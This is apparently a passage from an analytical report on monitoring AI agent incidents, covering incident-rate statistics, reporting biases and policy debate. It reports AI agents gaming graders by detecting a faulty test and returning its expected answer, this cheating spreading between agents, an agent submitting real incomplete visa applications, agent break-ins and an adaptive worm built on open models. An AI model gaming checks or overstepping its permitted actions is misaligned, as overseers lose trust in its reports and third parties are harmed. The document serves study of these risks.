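Suppose developers record 40 serious incidents in 2027 and 80 in 2028, while agent runs rise from 10 million to 40 million. The rate halves, from 4 to 2 incidents per million runs, but total harm doubles if the incidents are equally harmful. The rate matters to someone deciding whether to use an agent, while the total matters to a hospital that other people's agents might attack.

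*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) would classify this trend as "Mitigating", its category for harms where use grows but harm per use does not. Mengesha and colleagues say such a trend suggests that safeguards are working. That conclusion needs more evidence, because people may have started giving agents easier tasks. If only hard tasks cause incidents, and there were 5 million of them in 2027 and 10 million in 2028, the rate was 8 incidents per million hard tasks in both years, so the agents did not become safer.

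Chance can also make the rate appear to fall. With counts of 40 and 80, and incidents that occur independently, an apparent halving probably reflects a true fall of between a quarter and two-thirds. With counts of 4 and 8, it would be compatible with no improvement. Grave incidents are rarer still, and *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that demonstrating a difference in severe outcomes for automated cars takes hundreds of millions of miles.

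Better reporting can also raise the count. If developers detected a quarter of all incidents in 2027 and half in 2028, the 40 and 80 they recorded would both correspond to 160 actual incidents. Total harm would not have risen, and the rate would have fallen by three-quarters. A successful reporting law could therefore make accidents appear to increase in its first years.

Something like this may already have happened with chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mostly from news reports, for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They counted two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Some 2025 entries covered multiple cases, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. Such a statement can add thousands of cases to a database without any change in how chatbots behave.

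*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) argues that incident data usually reflect how people report incidents more than what happened. In the AI Incident Database, for example, one volunteer may submit many of the reports on an incident. The registry of agent incidents has a similar weakness. Real harm occurred in 24% of its records of generative AI agents taking action, but in 40% when the ten largest sources are excluded. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn against using their registry to estimate failure rates.

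Recent counts are also too low because reports arrive late. According to Hoefer, an Anthropic model that could not load a practice copy of a US visa form found the real one and submitted 20 incomplete applications in May and August 2026. The public learned of this in October. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes estimating such delays and adjusting the latest counts, as epidemiologists do with disease counts. This works only if the delays are fairly stable, but agent incidents have tended to emerge in batches when a company searches its logs.

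Bommasani and colleagues recommend that a reporting system start with a narrow list of harms, so that reports are consistent, and widen it as regulators learn more. That is sensible, but counts from before and after each change would not be comparable unless regulators also kept publishing a count under the old definition.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) comes closest to a current estimate, and concludes that AI use is rising substantially faster than incidents. This is weak evidence about agents because the paper's measure of use comes mostly from consumer products, and its incident index combines actual harms with thwarted misuse and lawsuits.

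### How agents differ from boilers and aircraft

Investigators of AI agents often have a nearly complete record of what the agent read, wrote and did. They can also restart the agent from the middle of a run and change one thing, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos 5 clearer clues that its target was real. The Therac-25's manufacturer could not reproduce the Hamilton overdose, and nobody could rerun a boiler explosion. But an agent may act differently on each replay, so a developer has to repeat a run many times to learn how likely the behaviour was.

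Developers can also correct an agent for every customer at once if it runs on the developers' servers. The Slammer worm, by contrast, spread through computers whose owners had not installed a six-month-old patch. But a bad change to a centrally updated agent reaches every customer just as quickly.

When developers replace models quickly, it is harder to keep what people have learned. Britain's AI Security Institute based its decision to allow internet access on its experience with earlier, less capable models. Even good evidence may be out of date before anyone can use it. To be 95% confident that a model causes fewer than one serious incident in 10 million runs, a developer needs about 30 million runs without one. At 5 million runs a month, this takes six months, and by then the developer may have released a new model.

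Copies of an agent can also fail together. If 100 clerks each independently have a 1% chance of making a dangerous mistake on any given day, an average of one makes it each day, and the chance that ten or more do so on the same day is less than one in a million. If 100 copies of an agent all make the mistake on the same 1% of days, the average is still one a day, but all 100 fail on the same day. A low average rate is therefore less reassuring for agents than for people. Different models can share flaws as well. Bommasani and colleagues cite research in which attacks that defeated one language model's safeguards also worked on many others.

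Nobody can centrally correct open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Regulators could tell clinics to stop using eleven Therac-25s, but they can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) points out that developers often can't see what happens when people run these models either. The paper describes a June 2026 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that such models could power a worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. If someone released a worm like that, there might be no company with the logs to explain it or the means to stop it.

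On balance, these differences should make it easier to find out why an agent failed but harder to be sure that the next one will not fail. This helps people learn about agents that a few companies run centrally, but makes it harder to learn about agents that anyone can copy.

### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents can fail together because they share flaws or because they pick up bad behaviour from one another. Vaid (2026) tested whether bad behaviour spreads this way in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded.

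Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade agents to bypass tests or write special code for them, and required agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. A typical cheat was code that detected the faulty test and returned its expected answer.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams, where each could read the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw cheating code labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

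Other experiments showed agents the same cheat with different labels. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line said that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw those cheats still cheated. Catching a violation is not enough to prevent copying if other agents can still read the method.

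Warnings worked much better before a cheat was accepted than after. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, and 82% did if it was marked as accepted. This resembles Vaughan's normalization of deviance.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but on the second, none of the 3,055 submissions was a cheat. Some of the gap between 44% and 2% may therefore reflect differences between the problems rather than the influence of neighbours.

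The results may not apply to every agent. One OpenAI model accounted for 80% of the total, which counts an agent again in each round. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so how the models rank may depend on the task.

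Agents copied each other less in a Google DeepMind experiment. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, reports that 100 Gemini agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. One found a way to fool the grader, and the trick spread in 27 minutes. Of the agents, 14% cheated and about a quarter raised the alarm, but Vaid notes that the agents that raised it had no means of stopping the others.

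It is less clear how much contagion contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that agents probably found the message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. If so, the high share of agents that joined in after finding the board exaggerates its influence. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem because Vaid chose which agents saw a cheat. They are good evidence that contagion can happen, but not that it caused this attack.

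For the effect test, developers should therefore measure teams of agents as well as single agents, because a correction could pass every test on one agent and still fail when hundreds of copies share a file.

### Whether to welcome small accidents

The Foundation for American Innovation and Bommasani and colleagues draw opposite lessons from the Morris worm. The foundation sees the worm as a relatively harmless accident that experts could take apart and understand, and that prepared people for deliberate attacks. It considers the messages that OpenAI's agents left similarly useful, because criminals who deploy agents will not disclose their methods. The foundation wants better capacity to respond, and fears that reflexively prohibiting whole categories of experiments would hold back progress without making anyone safer.

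Bommasani and colleagues see the worm as a missed opportunity. Despite earlier warnings, policymakers dealt only with individual incidents until the internet's original design was too entrenched to replace. They warn that choices about AI could become entrenched in the same way, and that the chance to influence them may not last.

The paper's example suggests a strong reply to the foundation, because the 1988 worm was an accident that did limited damage, and people still left the underlying flaws in place for decades. The paper also points out that better code could have let the worm run undetected for months, so it was partly luck that the damage was limited.

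The foundation could answer that people who act early have to guess which danger matters. California's reporting law, for example, did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. Redesigning the internet early might also have sacrificed some of its benefits, which Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge came partly from the same design choices that made it insecure. They estimate that poor internet security costs consumers 0.9% to 4.1% of GDP a year, but nobody knows how much of that loss an earlier redesign would have prevented.

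The foundation also argues that society may reasonably decide that an accident costs less than rebuilding a technology. That reasoning works when losses are limited, but if the costs of agent incidents are distributed like those of nuclear accidents, whose fitted distribution has no finite average, small accidents are little help in predicting what the next one will cost. Incident response took most of two decades to develop after the worm, and the foundation accepts that AI does not allow that much time.

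Neither side can prove its case from the worm alone, because a single case cannot show what would have happened otherwise. The worm shows that an accident can produce a new institution within weeks and leave the flaw unfixed, but not that stricter rules in 1980 would have worked or that banning risky experiments would have failed. Still, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, finds that comparisons can supply useful concepts, show which failed approaches to avoid and widen the range of options people consider, even when the technologies differ greatly.

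The nuclear comparison also shows that a large shock may not bring reform, even when the evidence of harm is overwhelming. After the atomic bombings of 1945, governments seriously discussed putting nuclear technology under international control, but the plan failed amid Cold War rivalry, secrecy and concerns about sovereignty. The bombings were deliberate, so this case does not test whether people learn from accidents.

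The case for waiting is weakest when the precaution is easy and somebody has already identified the danger. Developers don't need another break-in to justify checking that a test machine is offline. The foundation's concern is a stronger argument against permanent bans. Banning hacking tests would have prevented most of the known break-ins, but also made it harder to discover what agents can do before criminals use them. A temporary pause after each control incident has much smaller drawbacks and would have been enough on 5 July 2026.
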